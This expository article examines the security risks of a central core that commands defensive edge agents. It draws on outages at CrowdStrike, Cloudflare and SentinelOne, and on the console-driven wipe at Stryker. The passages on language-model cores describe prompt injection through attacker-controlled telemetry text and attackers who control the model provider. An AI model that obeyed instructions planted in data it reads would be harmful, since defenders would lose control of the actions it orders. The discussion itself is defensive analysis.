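# Security risks of a central core that directs many defensive agents

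## How a central core directs defensive agents

Large organisations usually defend their computers with a central system, called the core, and a small program, called an edge agent, on each laptop, server or network device. Each edge agent monitors its device and sends the core telemetry, which includes logs, metrics, traces and alerts. The core compares telemetry from the whole organisation, assesses whether an attack is under way and sends back orders, such as to block a connection, cut a machine off from the network, install a patch or delete a file. An order that changes something on a device is called an instruction.

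A core may consist of fixed rules, a policy learned by trial and error, a language model, or a combination of these. Any of these can change thousands of machines within minutes, which is why defenders want a core and why its failures matter. The core can break or make mistakes, an attacker can take over its authority, or an attacker can mislead it while it works as designed.

### The loop from observation to action

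The usual description of the loop comes from autonomic computing, a line of research on computer systems that adjust themselves. *Security Operations & Incident Management* (Debar, 2021) applies it to security in four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute), which all draw on a shared store of knowledge about the network and known attacks. Industry automated the steps roughly in that order. Network intrusion detectors, sold since 1996, automated monitoring and part of the analysis. Security information and event management (SIEM) platforms then gathered the alerts from many detectors in one place. There the core correlates the alerts by grouping those that stem from the same threat, adding context such as the affected machine's known weaknesses, and discarding those that look false.

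Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms came last, and they carry out the response by following playbooks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes a playbook as a predefined set of actions for a specific security event. Its examples of these actions are quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials.

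In August 2026, Microsoft published the timings of one complete pass through the loop. A user at QNET, a direct-selling company, opened a malicious file, which fetched more code from the attacker's server. At 09:23:20, two detection engines in Defender, Microsoft's security suite, raised alerts. The core correlated them, looked for signs that the attack had spread, found none, and at 09:25:02 decided to isolate the machine. The playbook started 14 seconds later, and the machine was off the network 12 seconds after that. The whole pass took 128 seconds, including 102 to reach the verdict, and no person took part. Microsoft chose the case, and a single infected workstation with no sign of spread is about the easiest decision such a system will face, so the example is good evidence of how fast the loop can run but weak evidence of how well it judges.

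An isolated machine stays connected to Defender so that staff can investigate and release it remotely. Apart from any exceptions the customer defines, this connection to the core is the only one that isolation leaves open. Isolating a machine therefore doesn't protect it from an attacker who already controls the core.

Two kinds of product put such agents on devices. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches a machine, reports to a central service and can act on the machine. Defender includes EDR software. An endpoint management system is a console from which administrators configure, update or wipe an organisation's devices. Companies buy these systems for routine administration, but they have the same structure as a defensive core, and a wipe is more drastic than any command most security tools send.

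To do any of this, an agent needs more power over the machine than the intruder has. For example, according to Microsoft's configuration guide for Defender, the product's identity sensor runs on domain controllers, the servers that check logins on a Windows network. By default, it disables accounts there using LocalSystem, a built-in account with almost unlimited rights over the machine. Microsoft also advises customers in the guide to look out for scripts that routinely re-enable active employees' accounts, since such a script could undo the core's order during an attack.

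Centralising helps defenders detect attacks spread across many machines. A single failed login is unremarkable, but if three hundred machines each record one within a minute, they are probably under attack, and only a system that receives all the records can detect the pattern. Central storage also keeps logs away from intruders who delete them to hide their tracks, as the Australian Signals Directorate points out, and a common log format lets a team adopt detection rules that others wrote. A rule written after an attack on one site can protect every other site the same day, and all devices follow one policy instead of whatever a local administrator last set. However, the central system can only detect activity that appears in the logs it receives. In the Directorate's example, an organisation that collects logs from ten of its twelve login servers has a blind spot at the other two.

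### What runs without a person

In 2021 Debar found that operators were clearly reluctant to automate the last step of the loop. They feared losing control of complex networks, and a countermeasure could hurt the business more than the attack did, at least temporarily. So analysts sent their requests to the network team through a ticketing system. This was slow, but many teams valued the delay because it gave someone a chance to notice a false alarm.

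Vendors have since automated a short list of actions that staff can reverse. Microsoft's documentation of its automatic attack disruption lists four main ones: blocking communication with a suspicious device, isolating a compromised device, disabling a user account, and restricting what a suspect account can reach on protected machines. Isolation, the newest, entered preview in 2026, as reported in iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. It applies to workstations and ends automatically after a set period. Other firms have also automated responses to compromised accounts. In July 2026, SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* described a commercial AI agent that contains hijacked Microsoft 365 and Google accounts on its own when its confidence is high.

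People still do the slower work of finding the root cause, repairing the machine and deciding whether to end an isolation early. They also decide in advance what the core may act on. A Defender customer can exclude particular devices, accounts and addresses, or set a whole group of devices to no automated response, though Microsoft advises against doing either widely. Microsoft's guide states that attack disruption acts without approval on devices set to "semi" automation, the setting between full automation and none, although an administrator might expect it to wait. None of these products lists wiping a device among its automatic actions.

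Microsoft requires at least 99% precision for containment, meaning that at least 99% of the core's positive verdicts must be correct. Microsoft's *The agentic SOC* gives a figure of 99.99% and reports tens of thousands of contained attacks a month. Over 10,000 containments, 99% precision would mean 100 mistakes and 99.99% would mean one. Both figures come from the vendor. More importantly, precision measured on ordinary production traffic, where nobody is trying to make the core err, is a poor guide to how often it would err against an attacker who has studied the detector and wants a false verdict.

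### A language model as the core

A playbook assigns the same action to the same event, so an engineer can read it beforehand and know what the response will be. A language model reads free text and composes a response, which lets it handle attacks for which nobody wrote a rule but makes the response harder to predict. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* is an engineer's account of a system in a large telecoms operator's 5G core network. It rejects a simple design in which one large model receives all the telemetry and issues the responses, because the telemetry does not fit into the model's input, the output varies from run to run, and a single edit to the prompt changes the behaviour of the whole operation.

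In the operator's system, a statistical filter passes only unusual events to the language-model agents, which classify them, write new detection rules and propose containment. A reviewer agent then submits each proposal to a fixed policy written as code. The system executes the proposal, rejects it, or hands it to a human analyst with the agents' reasoning attached. Proposals that affect certain sensitive network elements always go to the analyst. By the operator's own internal measurements, detection and response times both fell by about 40% compared with its previous set-up, and the agents produced more than eighty detection rules. CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar platform that the French operator Orange was rolling out in June 2026.

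Elsewhere the model mostly reads data and proposes actions. In Microsoft's two-layer scheme, fixed policy automatically stops known attack patterns, and AI agents investigate. In the company's own operations, the agents automate 75% of phishing and malware investigations under staff supervision. Google Cloud's published design for security-operations agents includes a human approval step. Security Boulevard's *AI-Powered Security Operations* (2025) reports that Microsoft advises customers to "start with read, triage, analyze, and then graduate to act". As of late 2026, some customers let agents act within narrow limits.

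A system that divides the reasoning among several agents still has a core. In the telecoms system, every outward action passes through one reviewer. *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity* (Kojukhov and Bovshover, 2026) criticises present platforms as pipelines with central and opaque coordination, and proposes agents that form rival hypotheses and negotiate over them through a generative model. But the authority to act in this design still comes from a single judgement function. It weighs uncertainty and disagreement, then chooses to act, escalate, defer or gather more evidence. The paper tests the design on benchmark datasets and simulations. *Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Alqithami, 2024) describes a core that learned its policy by playing against a simulated attacker. Local agents block suspicious traffic themselves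 and send summaries to a global coordinator, which can isolate networks or force restarts. Even in simulation, the most drastic orders, such as quarantining every subsystem, trigger a separate safety check.

A language model adds to the risk mainly by giving attackers a new way in. Telemetry is full of text that outsiders can influence, such as file names, web addresses and email subject lines. A rule only compares this text with a pattern, but a language model may mistake it for an instruction. Attackers can exploit this by planting instructions in the text, which is called prompt injection. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*, a conceptual design from November 2026, not a product, therefore assumes that any telemetry may be hostile, keeps authorisation outside the model and has people approve high-impact steps.

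### A hospital group with 10,000 devices

A hypothetical hospital group has 10,000 devices under one core. Most are office computers, but some are clinically critical: the server that holds medication records, the workstations that show the monitors in intensive care, and the equipment that controls infusion pumps. The edge agents can do four things to a device: monitor it, which changes nothing; rate-limit it, which slows its traffic; isolate it; or wipe it, which erases its data and leaves staff to rebuild it from a backup, if there is one.

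Hospitals are a natural place for such a system. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) lists them among the infrastructure that AI-driven hacking threatens and that defensive AI should protect. It adds that the defensive systems need hardening against tampering because they are so deeply embedded. Isolating a device is harder to reverse fully in a hospital than in an office. Staff can lift the isolation with one order, but by then a ward may have spent forty minutes without medication records. At 99% precision, an average of one in every hundred devices the core isolates will be healthy. If that device is a laptop in the accounts department, someone loses a morning of work.

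### Fault, compromise and manipulation

Suppose the core orders 2,000 hospital devices isolated, including the medication server, and none of them is infected. The disruption would look the same to ward staff whatever the cause, but different causes require different safeguards.

A fault may cause the core to misdirect its agents without any attacker being involved. For example, a supplier may ship a detection rule that happens to match a hospital's own backup software, and the core may then apply it everywhere. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured platform can treat normal behaviour as an incident and isolate it. A crash of the core or its agents is also a fault, as in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when the security company's defective update brought down Windows machines around the world.

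The cause may be compromise, meaning that an attacker has stolen an administrator's login and used the console to give the order. The edge agents accept the order because it passes every check they can apply. The attacker can choose any action the core can perform, and could have ordered a wipe, which would have been worse for the hospital than isolation. Attackers used an organisation's own management authority against it in this way when they attacked the medical-technology company Stryker.

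An attacker can also manipulate the core by feeding it false evidence. For example, an attacker who controls only a reception-desk computer can produce traffic and log entries that look like ransomware spreading from the medication server. The core, working as designed, then responds as it would to real ransomware. False evidence can also lead the core to leave a machine alone when it should isolate it. Manipulation requires far less initial access than compromising the core, but it also gives the attacker less control, because the core issues only instructions that the false evidence seems to justify.

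These attacks need different remedies, as digital signatures show. The core signs each instruction with a secret key, and the edge agent checks the signature before it acts. A valid signature proves that the instruction came from the holder of the key and that nobody altered it on the way, so the agent can reject instructions that an outsider forges and sends over the network. It doesn't show whether someone misled the sender, so in the reception desk case the order is wrong even though the signature is genuine. Signatures also don't help once an attacker is at the console, because the core then signs the attacker's orders too.

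Remedies for the other failures have similar gaps. A standby copy of the core can take over after a crash, but it will produce the same wrong verdict if it receives the same false telemetry. Staged rollout sends a change to a small share of machines first and expands only if they stay healthy. This catches a defective update, but an attacker with full control of the console may be able to skip the stages. Stricter checks on telemetry make manipulation harder but don't stop an attacker with a stolen password.

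### What each part has to trust

In engineering, one component trusts another when it acts on the other's output without checking it independently. *Distributed Systems Security* (Suri, 2021) sorts the weak points of distributed systems by function: access, data transfer, coordination between parts, and the data itself. A defensive core involves the following trust relations.

| Who trusts | What they trust | What can go wrong in the hospital |
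|---|---|---|
| Edge agent | The instruction channel: a properly authenticated order comes from the core's rightful operators | Whoever holds the console or the signing key can wipe any device (compromise) |
| Edge agent | The core's judgement | A mistaken or misled core takes a healthy server offline (fault or manipulation) |
| Core | Telemetry | False log entries make the medication server look infected (manipulation) |
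| Core | Its inventory of devices | An outdated entry lists an intensive-care workstation as an office computer (fault) |
| Core and edge agents | The update supplier | A defective update stops devices at every site (fault); a tampered one installs the attacker's code on them (compromise) |
| Staff who approve actions | The core's account of the incident | An analyst approves a harmful order because the summary is wrong (fault or manipulation) |

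The telemetry channel is harder to secure than the instruction channel, although both run between the same machines. Few parties should be able to issue instructions, so the hospital can closely guard a small number of keys and logins. Telemetry comes from all 10,000 devices, and a defence meant to find intruders has to assume that intruders already control some of them. Encryption and device certificates can establish which machine sent a log entry, but not whether the entry is true, because the machine that sent it may be under attack.

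## Single points of failure: faults and outages at the core

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. Whether a core is one depends on the job. In the hospital group, nobody can follow an attack from one ward to the next without the core, so it is a single point of failure for that job. An edge agent can block known malware without the core, using the rules already stored on its laptop. Keeping the laptop running shouldn't depend on the core at all, but a bad order from the core can still stop the laptop from working.

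A faulty core does harm in two ways. It can stop sending instructions, in which case protection weakens over hours or days as the agents' rules go out of date. It can also send a bad instruction to every agent, which can do all its damage within minutes, over a connection that is working normally.

### A core that falls silent

SentinelOne, which sells EDR software, lost its core for almost six and a half hours on 29 May 2025. SentinelOne (2025) blamed an old control system that it was about to retire. At 13:37 UTC, the creation of a new account triggered this system, which compared the network's settings with an outdated record, treated the differences as errors and restored an empty table of network routes. SentinelOne's servers lost contact with one another in every region. Engineers finished rebuilding the routes at 20:05, and the backlog of customer data took until the next morning to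 clear.

The agents on customers' machines kept blocking malware throughout the outage because they make those decisions locally. But the customers' security teams were "flying blind", according to Axios' *SentinelOne says services restored after hours-long outage* (2025). They couldn't see what the agents had blocked, assess an attack in progress or order a response by hand. The case is fair evidence that an agent can work for some hours without its core, but weaker evidence that it can handle a skilled intruder alone, because local rules might miss the intruder and only an analyst at the console could then stop them.

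Backup servers are the usual remedy when a central core stops responding. They work when the fault stays within one server, as a power failure might. In SentinelOne's outage, the fault extended beyond one server because the same automated process deleted network routes in all regions at once.

Backup servers don't protect against a bad instruction and can make things worse, because a standby copies the main server's data, including any faulty file, and then reliably delivers that file. Cloudflare, whose network filters and carries traffic for many websites, had this sort of failure on 18 November 2025. Its core sends every machine a file that a machine-learning model uses to recognise automated visitors, or bots. A change to database permissions caused the query that builds this file to return duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally held about 60 entries, but the duplicates took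 it over the limit of 200 in the machines' software. The software failed, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages for about three hours.

Cloudflare was updating its database cluster in stages, but this didn't contain the fault. Every five minutes, the core rebuilt the file by querying the cluster and sent it to the whole network. The file was bad whenever the query ran on an updated part of the cluster, so the network alternately failed and recovered, which the engineers at first took for an attack. Eventually every database server had the update, and every new file was bad. Staging a change to the core does little to contain a fault if the core's output still goes everywhere at once.

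### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

The largest failure of this kind came from CrowdStrike, which makes the EDR product Falcon. CrowdStrike sends Falcon's agents new software versions and small content files with patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for. The content files are configuration data, and the company sends them often because attackers' techniques change. Each file is in effect an instruction, since it changes what the agent does on the machine.

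CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong. In February 2024, the company released version 7.11 of the agent with a new type of pattern for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the agent's code supplied only 20. The mismatch had no effect for almost five months because every pattern of the new type had a wildcard in the twenty-first field. A wildcard matches anything, so the agent never had to read the missing value.

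On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific match in field 21. A checking program called the Content Validator had passed them because it relied on the definition, which had 21 fields, rather than on what the agent's code supplied. On customers' machines, the agent tried to read a twenty-first value, ran past the end of its list into invalid memory, and crashed. Part of the agent runs in the kernel, the part of Windows that controls the rest of the machine, so a crash there brings down the whole computer.

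The tests missed the same problem as the validator. CrowdStrike's twelve automated test cases all used a wildcard in field 21, and a stress test in March used a pattern that matched any value. Four patterns then worked without trouble on customers' machines. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) cites the March test, trust in the validator and these earlier successes as the grounds for releasing the file, but none of this evidence involved a specific value in field 21.

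CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Macs, Linux machines and Windows machines that were offline then were unaffected. About 8.5 million Windows devices went down, according to Axios. They restarted endlessly or stopped in recovery mode, disrupting airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. Fortune 500 companies alone lost more than $5 billion, according to CIO Dive. Withdrawing the file didn't fix machines that could no longer start, because a core can't send a correction to an agent that isn't running. By 29 July, ten days after the release, about 99% of the agents were online again.

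CrowdStrike already released new versions of its agent in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content files bypassed both safeguards. A hospital that had chosen to keep an older version received the faulty file as quickly as everyone else, and its machines crashed too if that version was 7.11 or later.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

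Most of CrowdStrike's repairs address the specific fault that caused the outage. On 25 July 2024, it added a check that stops the agent from reading past the end of its list. Two days later, its build tools began comparing the number of fields in each definition with the number the code supplies. Stricter checks in the validator were due by 19 August, and new automated tests put a specific value in every field. Several of these measures would each have prevented the outage, but they protect mainly against similar mistakes.

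The more general fix was to release content in stages. CrowdStrike now sends new patterns to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, called rings, pausing after each one to check telemetry from the machines. This can catch faults that engineers didn't foresee, as long as they show up in the early rings. Customers can also choose where and when their machines take new content.

Microsoft requires security vendors in its partner programme to test their incident response and follow safe deployment practices for updates, including gradual release (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). It has also added Quick Machine Recovery, which repairs some start-up failures remotely, addressing the slowest part of the 2024 recovery.

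The deeper change is to move security software out of the kernel. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced on 17 November 2026 that its Windows endpoint security platform was generally available on Windows 11. The platform lets security products monitor files and processes, and block activity, from user mode, where ordinary programs run and a crash usually stops only the program that crashed. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release their first products on it at the end of 2026, CrowdStrike in the first quarter of 2027 and SentinelOne in the first half of 2027. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its kernel-level protection, so it is evidently keeping its kernel code for now.

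Vendors have reasons to hesitate before moving their software to user mode. Experts whom CIO Dive interviewed in March 2026, before the platform's general release, warned that user-mode software is slower and easier for malware to switch off, because it runs with the same privileges as the malware. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET expected some functions to run in the kernel and others outside it, and thought the 2024 outage would probably have been much less severe if the software had run in user mode. That seems right for a crash, but user mode wouldn't limit the harm from a mistaken order to isolate 2,000 hospital devices, because an agent can carry out that order without kernel access.

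### Staged rollout and its cost in delay

Suppose a vendor protects one million machines and releases each update in rings, first to 1% of them, then to 10% after an hour and to all of them after two hours. If a fault becomes visible within 15 minutes and the vendor then stops the release, the faulty update reaches only 10,000 machines. Without rings, all one million would have it before anyone noticed the fault.

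A staged rollout also delays good updates. The first 10,000 machines get the update immediately, the next 90,000 an hour later, and the remaining 900,000 two hours after the first. If the update blocks an attack already in progress, nine-tenths of the fleet stays vulnerable to it for two hours.

Which risk is greater depends on how often updates are faulty and how fast the attack spreads. If one update in a thousand would crash every machine it reached, the rings save 990 machines per update on average. If a crashed machine and an attacked one count as equally bad, delay does more harm only when the attacker hits more than 990 waiting machines that the update would have protected. Few attacks reach that many of one vendor's customers' machines in two hours, but a fast worm could. An attack can also do more damage than a crash, for instance by destroying data, which lowers the threshold.

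The vendor can shorten the delay and still keep the rings. If a fault becomes visible after 15 minutes, a one-hour gap between rings leaves 45 minutes to stop the release. Gaps of 20 minutes would protect the whole fleet within 40 minutes and still confine the damage to 10,000 machines, but the vendor would have only five minutes to stop the release and would probably have to do so automatically. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its file in 2024. If halting a release with hourly rings had taken that long, the file would also have reached the second ring.

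Shorter gaps also catch fewer slow faults, and some faults outlast any practical gap. CrowdStrike's mismatch between 20 and 21 fields was in the agent software, which did go through a staged rollout, but it passed every stage because nothing triggered it until July. Microsoft similarly traced a November 2026 outage, which disrupted Outlook and Teams around the world, partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun deploying in the summer, according to Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

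The usefulness of the first ring also depends on which devices are in it. In the hospital group, 1% is 100 devices. If the administrators choose 100 office computers, the ring won't reveal faults that affect only the medication server or the workstations in intensive care. Including the medication server would make it one of the first devices exposed to a fault. The administrators could instead include a spare server that runs the same software but isn't in clinical use, though they would then have another machine to maintain.

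During 2026, AI increased the pressure to fix software flaws quickly, because AI tools find them in large numbers and attackers use AI to exploit them sooner. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that in June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave civilian federal agencies three calendar days to deal with the most serious flaws. An agency can fix the vulnerable system, disable it or take it off the internet. In the same directive, CISA (2026) tells agencies to put off work on lower-risk flaws.

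This deadline is a weak reason to skip the rings, because two hours is less than 3% of three days, and even rings a day apart would reach every machine after 48 hours. The larger number of patches is, if anything, a reason to keep the rings, since a vendor that ships twice as many updates with the same error rate will ship twice as many faulty ones. The Associated Press notes that the race to patch can cause glitches. Rings do conflict with the need for speed when detection rules and emergency blocks must go out during a live attack, where minutes count.

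Cloudflare's second outage, on 5 December 2025, arose under this pressure. The company was changing the settings of a security tool to protect customers against a flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, as Plushcap's *Code Orange* summarises. The change reached the whole network within seconds, without a test group or an automatic way to reverse it. Cloudflare then spent about two quarters bringing configuration changes under the same gradual release process as its software. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, the finished work would have prevented both outages. However, another outage, on 20 February 2026, began with a change that engineers had made under this programme to replace a manual procedure with a safer automated one, as Cloudflare (2026) acknowledged.

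### What an agent should do when the core is silent

An agent that loses contact with its core needs a rule for what to allow. It can keep applying its last policy, fail open by allowing whatever it can no longer check, or fail closed by blocking it. The right choice depends heavily on the device and differs between the medication server and an office laptop.

| Behaviour | Medication server | Office laptop |
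|---|---|---|
| Keep the last policy | Wards keep their records; the agent stops known attacks but may miss new ones | The user keeps working with yesterday's protection |
| Fail open | Wards keep their records, but malware can run unchecked on a machine that every ward uses | The user keeps working, perhaps on a hotel network with no protection |
| Fail closed | Wards lose medication records because of a fault in a distant data centre | The user stops working whenever the connection drops |

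Failing closed is wrong for the medication server, because blocking the server would do more harm than most attacks. It is also less safe than it looks for the laptop, because laptops lose contact with the core on train journeys, and people who can't work will press the IT department to remove the agent. Failing open avoids both problems but helps an intruder who can cut the connection. The best starting point for both devices is to keep the last policy, as SentinelOne's agents did in May 2025. *Code Orange* (2026), sysdesign-wiki's summary of what Cloudflare concluded after its outages, calls this approach "fail stale" and ranks it above the other two.

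If the loss of contact continues, the devices should respond differently. After three days, say, the laptop could lose access to patient records until it reconnects, since its rules are old and its user can borrow another machine. The medication server should never lock itself, but its agent could alert local staff, who can then decide whether to cut the server's internet connection while keeping the wards connected.

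Failing closed still makes sense for a narrow function such as granting new logins. During the November outage, Cloudflare's Access service, which checks who may use a company's internal applications, blocked most people who tried to log in. Nobody got in unchecked, and people already logged in kept their access. A hospital could also block new remote logins during an outage, if ward staff had another way to reach the records.

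Agents that keep the last policy when the core fails also keep any mistake in it. If the core wrongly isolates the medication server and then crashes, the server stays isolated. If isolation blocks every connection except the one to the core, nobody can lift it remotely. An expiry time on the isolation order solves this only if the agent tracks the time itself and ends the isolation without the core.

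The same principle applies when the core sends files that the agent can't use. CrowdStrike's agents and Cloudflare's newer traffic software both crashed on a bad file when they could have rejected it and kept the previous one. Cloudflare's older software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers' rules treated that score as the mark of a bot, so customers who blocked bots also blocked large numbers of real people. An agent needs a way to record that a score is missing, or it may treat a healthy medication server as infected because the core failed to rate it. After the outage, Cloudflare decided to check files from its own core as strictly as it checks files from users.

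### Software monoculture

All these failures spread because thousands or millions of machines ran the same software and accepted the same file. The classic warning about such uniformity is *CyberInsecurity*, a report for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had opposed Microsoft in its antitrust case. The report focused on Windows, which accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that identical computers have identical flaws, so an attack that works on one works on all, and the damage cascades as each infected machine attacks others. Adding machines of the same kind protects against random faults but not against a cascade, because the attack can reach them too. Protection against a cascade requires a mixture of different systems.

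The report separates cascades from attacks on unique, indispensable systems such as flight control. It treats such attacks as a fairly minor concern because society knows which systems to protect and can concentrate its defenders there. A defensive core belongs in both categories because it is a unique system that experts guard closely and is directly connected to many identical agents. In the July 2024 outage, the core delivered the fault to each machine, so the fault did not have to spread between them.

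Critics replied that the warning understated the drawbacks of variety. In *Monoculture*, a printed exchange between Geer and Aucsmith (2003), Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their aircraft even though one design defect could ground them all. A uniform fleet is cheaper to buy, run and maintain. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) added that staff with two operating systems have two sets of vulnerabilities to track, and that patching and careful configuration already reduce the risk of a mass failure. Uniform computers are also easier to audit, because one check of the standard settings covers every machine that follows them. The three-day deadline of 2026 strengthens the case for uniformity, since an organisation with one system to patch is more likely to meet it.

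Bruce Schneier, who signed the 2003 report, later partly changed his mind. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he still called monoculture dangerous but found three flaws in the argument against it. First, computers with the same software differ in their firewalls, settings and patches, which is why the Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, variety is expensive, and one system that experts have locked down is safer than two that less expert staff look after. Third, two systems are little better than one, because an intruder needs to break into only the weaker one.

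The first of these points gives little reassurance about a core. Firewalls and local settings stop a worm because it comes from outside, but they have to let the core's files through. The third point is true of break-ins but not of outages. An intruder can enter through the weakest machine, so a second product gives the intruder another chance. After a faulty update, the harm depends on how many machines still work, and a hospital ward is far better off with half its computers than with none. Macs and Linux machines kept running in July 2024 because the faulty update affected only Windows.

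Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, proposed that everyone run the same software but that an automatic process vary each copy, for example by rearranging the program's memory so that an attack built for one copy fails on another. This compromise keeps most of the savings of a uniform fleet and makes mass attacks harder. It would have done little against CrowdStrike's file, because every copy of the agent would still have lacked the twenty-first value that the file required.

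It therefore makes sense for the hospital to vary its security products in only a few places. Running two EDR products across all 10,000 devices would double the work of patching and auditing and give intruders two products to attack. The case is stronger for the few functions that a ward can't do without. If two workstations in intensive care show the same monitors, they can run different security products that update on different days, so that one faulty file is unlikely to disable both. This doesn't help if both products rely on a shared component that fails.

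## Compromise: when an attacker holds the core's authority

Compromise means that an attacker can issue instructions that the edge agents accept as valid. The attacker can do this by logging in as someone authorized to give orders, or by controlling something the core relies on when it gives them. Neither method requires breaking the core or understanding how it reaches its verdicts.

### Routes to the core's authority

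The most direct route to the core's authority is an administrator's account. Defences against stolen passwords do little to stop an insider who already has a login. *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) describes an engineer who locked the company's other administrators out of its network in 2023. The attack came with a $750,000 extortion demand, and records describe plans to target thousands of computers. The engineer was sentenced to 32 months in prison.

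Scripts and services also log in with their own accounts, usually with nobody present to confirm the login on a phone. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes attackers who used compromised accounts of this kind, called service principals, along with AI agents to explore systems in Microsoft's Azure cloud and delete resources there. A core needs such an account on every system it acts on. A credential that lets a language-model agent isolate machines is worth stealing for the same reason as an administrator's.

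An attacker can also skip the login by exploiting a flaw in the management server. *10 Major Cyberattacks And Data Breaches In 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) includes exploits against management tools from Ivanti and Fortinet among the major attacks of early 2026. This route is worse than a stolen login in one respect, because the server enforces the rules on who may wipe which device, and an attacker who controls the server may be able to bypass them.

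The software supplier is a third way in. An attacker who controlled a security vendor's update channel could deliberately reach as many machines as CrowdStrike's faulty file did. Suppliers also often have standing access to their customers' systems. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (October 2026) described an attack on ConnectWise, which sells software to firms that run other companies' IT. The attackers used an AI system to speed up the work, then abused application credentials across the Microsoft 365 environments of many customers. They didn't need to break into each customer separately, because the customers had already given ConnectWise access. Jones's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users* (2026) reported that the company suspended its Cloud Backup service.

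A core built on a language model adds the model provider to this list. If the core sends its queries to a provider over the internet, anyone who can alter the model or its replies there can influence every customer's verdicts. The replies still arrive over a properly encrypted connection, so the customer sees nothing wrong. Running the model on the hospital's own servers removes the live connection, but the hospital still has to trust the model file it downloaded. If the core turns the model's replies straight into instructions, an attacker who controls the model effectively controls the core. If a fixed policy checks each proposal first, as in the telecoms operator's system, the attacker can do only what the policy allows.

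### Why the agents obey

Edge agents can't verify who is using the core's console. Designers make them follow the core's commands anyway, because if software on a laptop could overrule the core, an intruder on that laptop could prevent it from being isolated. The same design exposes every machine when an attacker controls the core.

Malware detection may miss a wipe carried out through a management console, because it looks for hostile files and programs that behave suspiciously, and the wipe needs neither. Software that the company installed triggers the operating system's own reset function, which erases the data. WaterISAC's *CISA Urges Endpoint Management System Hardening Following Stryker Incident* (2026), a note for water utilities, classes the Stryker attack as misuse of a trusted platform rather than exploitation of a conventional flaw. It adds that attackers increasingly prefer real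 credentials because other methods are easier to detect.

Signs of such an attack appear mostly in the console's records, such as a new administrator account created at an odd hour or hundreds of wipes a minute. Defenders should copy those records to a separate system and raise alerts from there, since an attacker with full rights over the console may be able to turn off its alerts.

### The attack on Stryker, 11 March 2026

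Stryker makes medical equipment, from hospital beds to surgical robots. The accounts of the attack come from parties with different knowledge and motives, and their figures differ.

Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describe a global disruption of its Microsoft environment that interrupted order processing, manufacturing and shipping. They say its products remained safe to use. Some operations planned for the week of 16 March with implants made for individual patients had to be rescheduled because of shipping delays. Stryker first reported no sign of malware, but corrected this on 23 March, saying investigators had found a malicious file that the attacker used to run commands and hide activity. The file couldn't spread. Malware detection could therefore have found this file, even if the wiping didn't depend on it. MedTech Dive reported that Kevin Lobo, the chief executive, later told investors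 the attack had wiped 40,000 laptops.

CISA's more cautious alert of 18 March, to which Stryker and Microsoft contributed, confirms that the attack affected Stryker's Microsoft environment but does not give the number of devices or name an attacker (CISA, 2026). It tells organisations to protect themselves against the misuse of legitimate endpoint management software. Researchers at Cisco Talos thought the attackers had "likely" reached the console of Intune, Microsoft's endpoint management system, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*. From there the attackers reportedly used the ordinary remote-wipe function, which is meant for erasing lost or stolen laptops.

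A source familiar with the attack told BleepingComputer, in a report that Fixed Intel reproduces, that the attacker wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC. The attacker had first compromised an administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator, the role with the widest rights in a Microsoft environment. These details come from one anonymous source. The device count is compatible with Lobo's figure, since Lobo counted only laptops and the source counted all devices.

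The attackers, a group called Handala that Check Point Research links to Iran, claimed to have wiped over 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and stolen 50 terabytes of data. BleepingComputer reported that investigators found no sign that any data had left the company. A group that wants publicity has reason to inflate such numbers, so the best-supported estimate is that the attack wiped tens of thousands of devices, including at least 40,000 laptops.

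On the first day, Stryker sent many employees home because they couldn't work, according to Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit (3)* (2026). Some employees had enrolled their own phones or computers in the company's system and lost personal data. Stryker didn't resume full operations until the first week of April. First-quarter sales grew by 2.6% to $6 billion, compared with growth of between 10% and nearly 12% in each quarter of 2025. One analyst put the shortfall against forecasts at about $317 million. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Stryker called the effect on first-quarter earnings material in a regulatory filing. But the company kept its forecast for the year, which suggests that most of the missing sales were delayed rather than lost.

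The damage extended as far as the management system's control. Stryker's hospital communication products kept working because they ran on Amazon's and Google's clouds or on customers' own servers and didn't depend on the company's Microsoft environment. An employee's private phone was exposed if its owner had enrolled it in the system to read work email.

### What carries over to a defensive core

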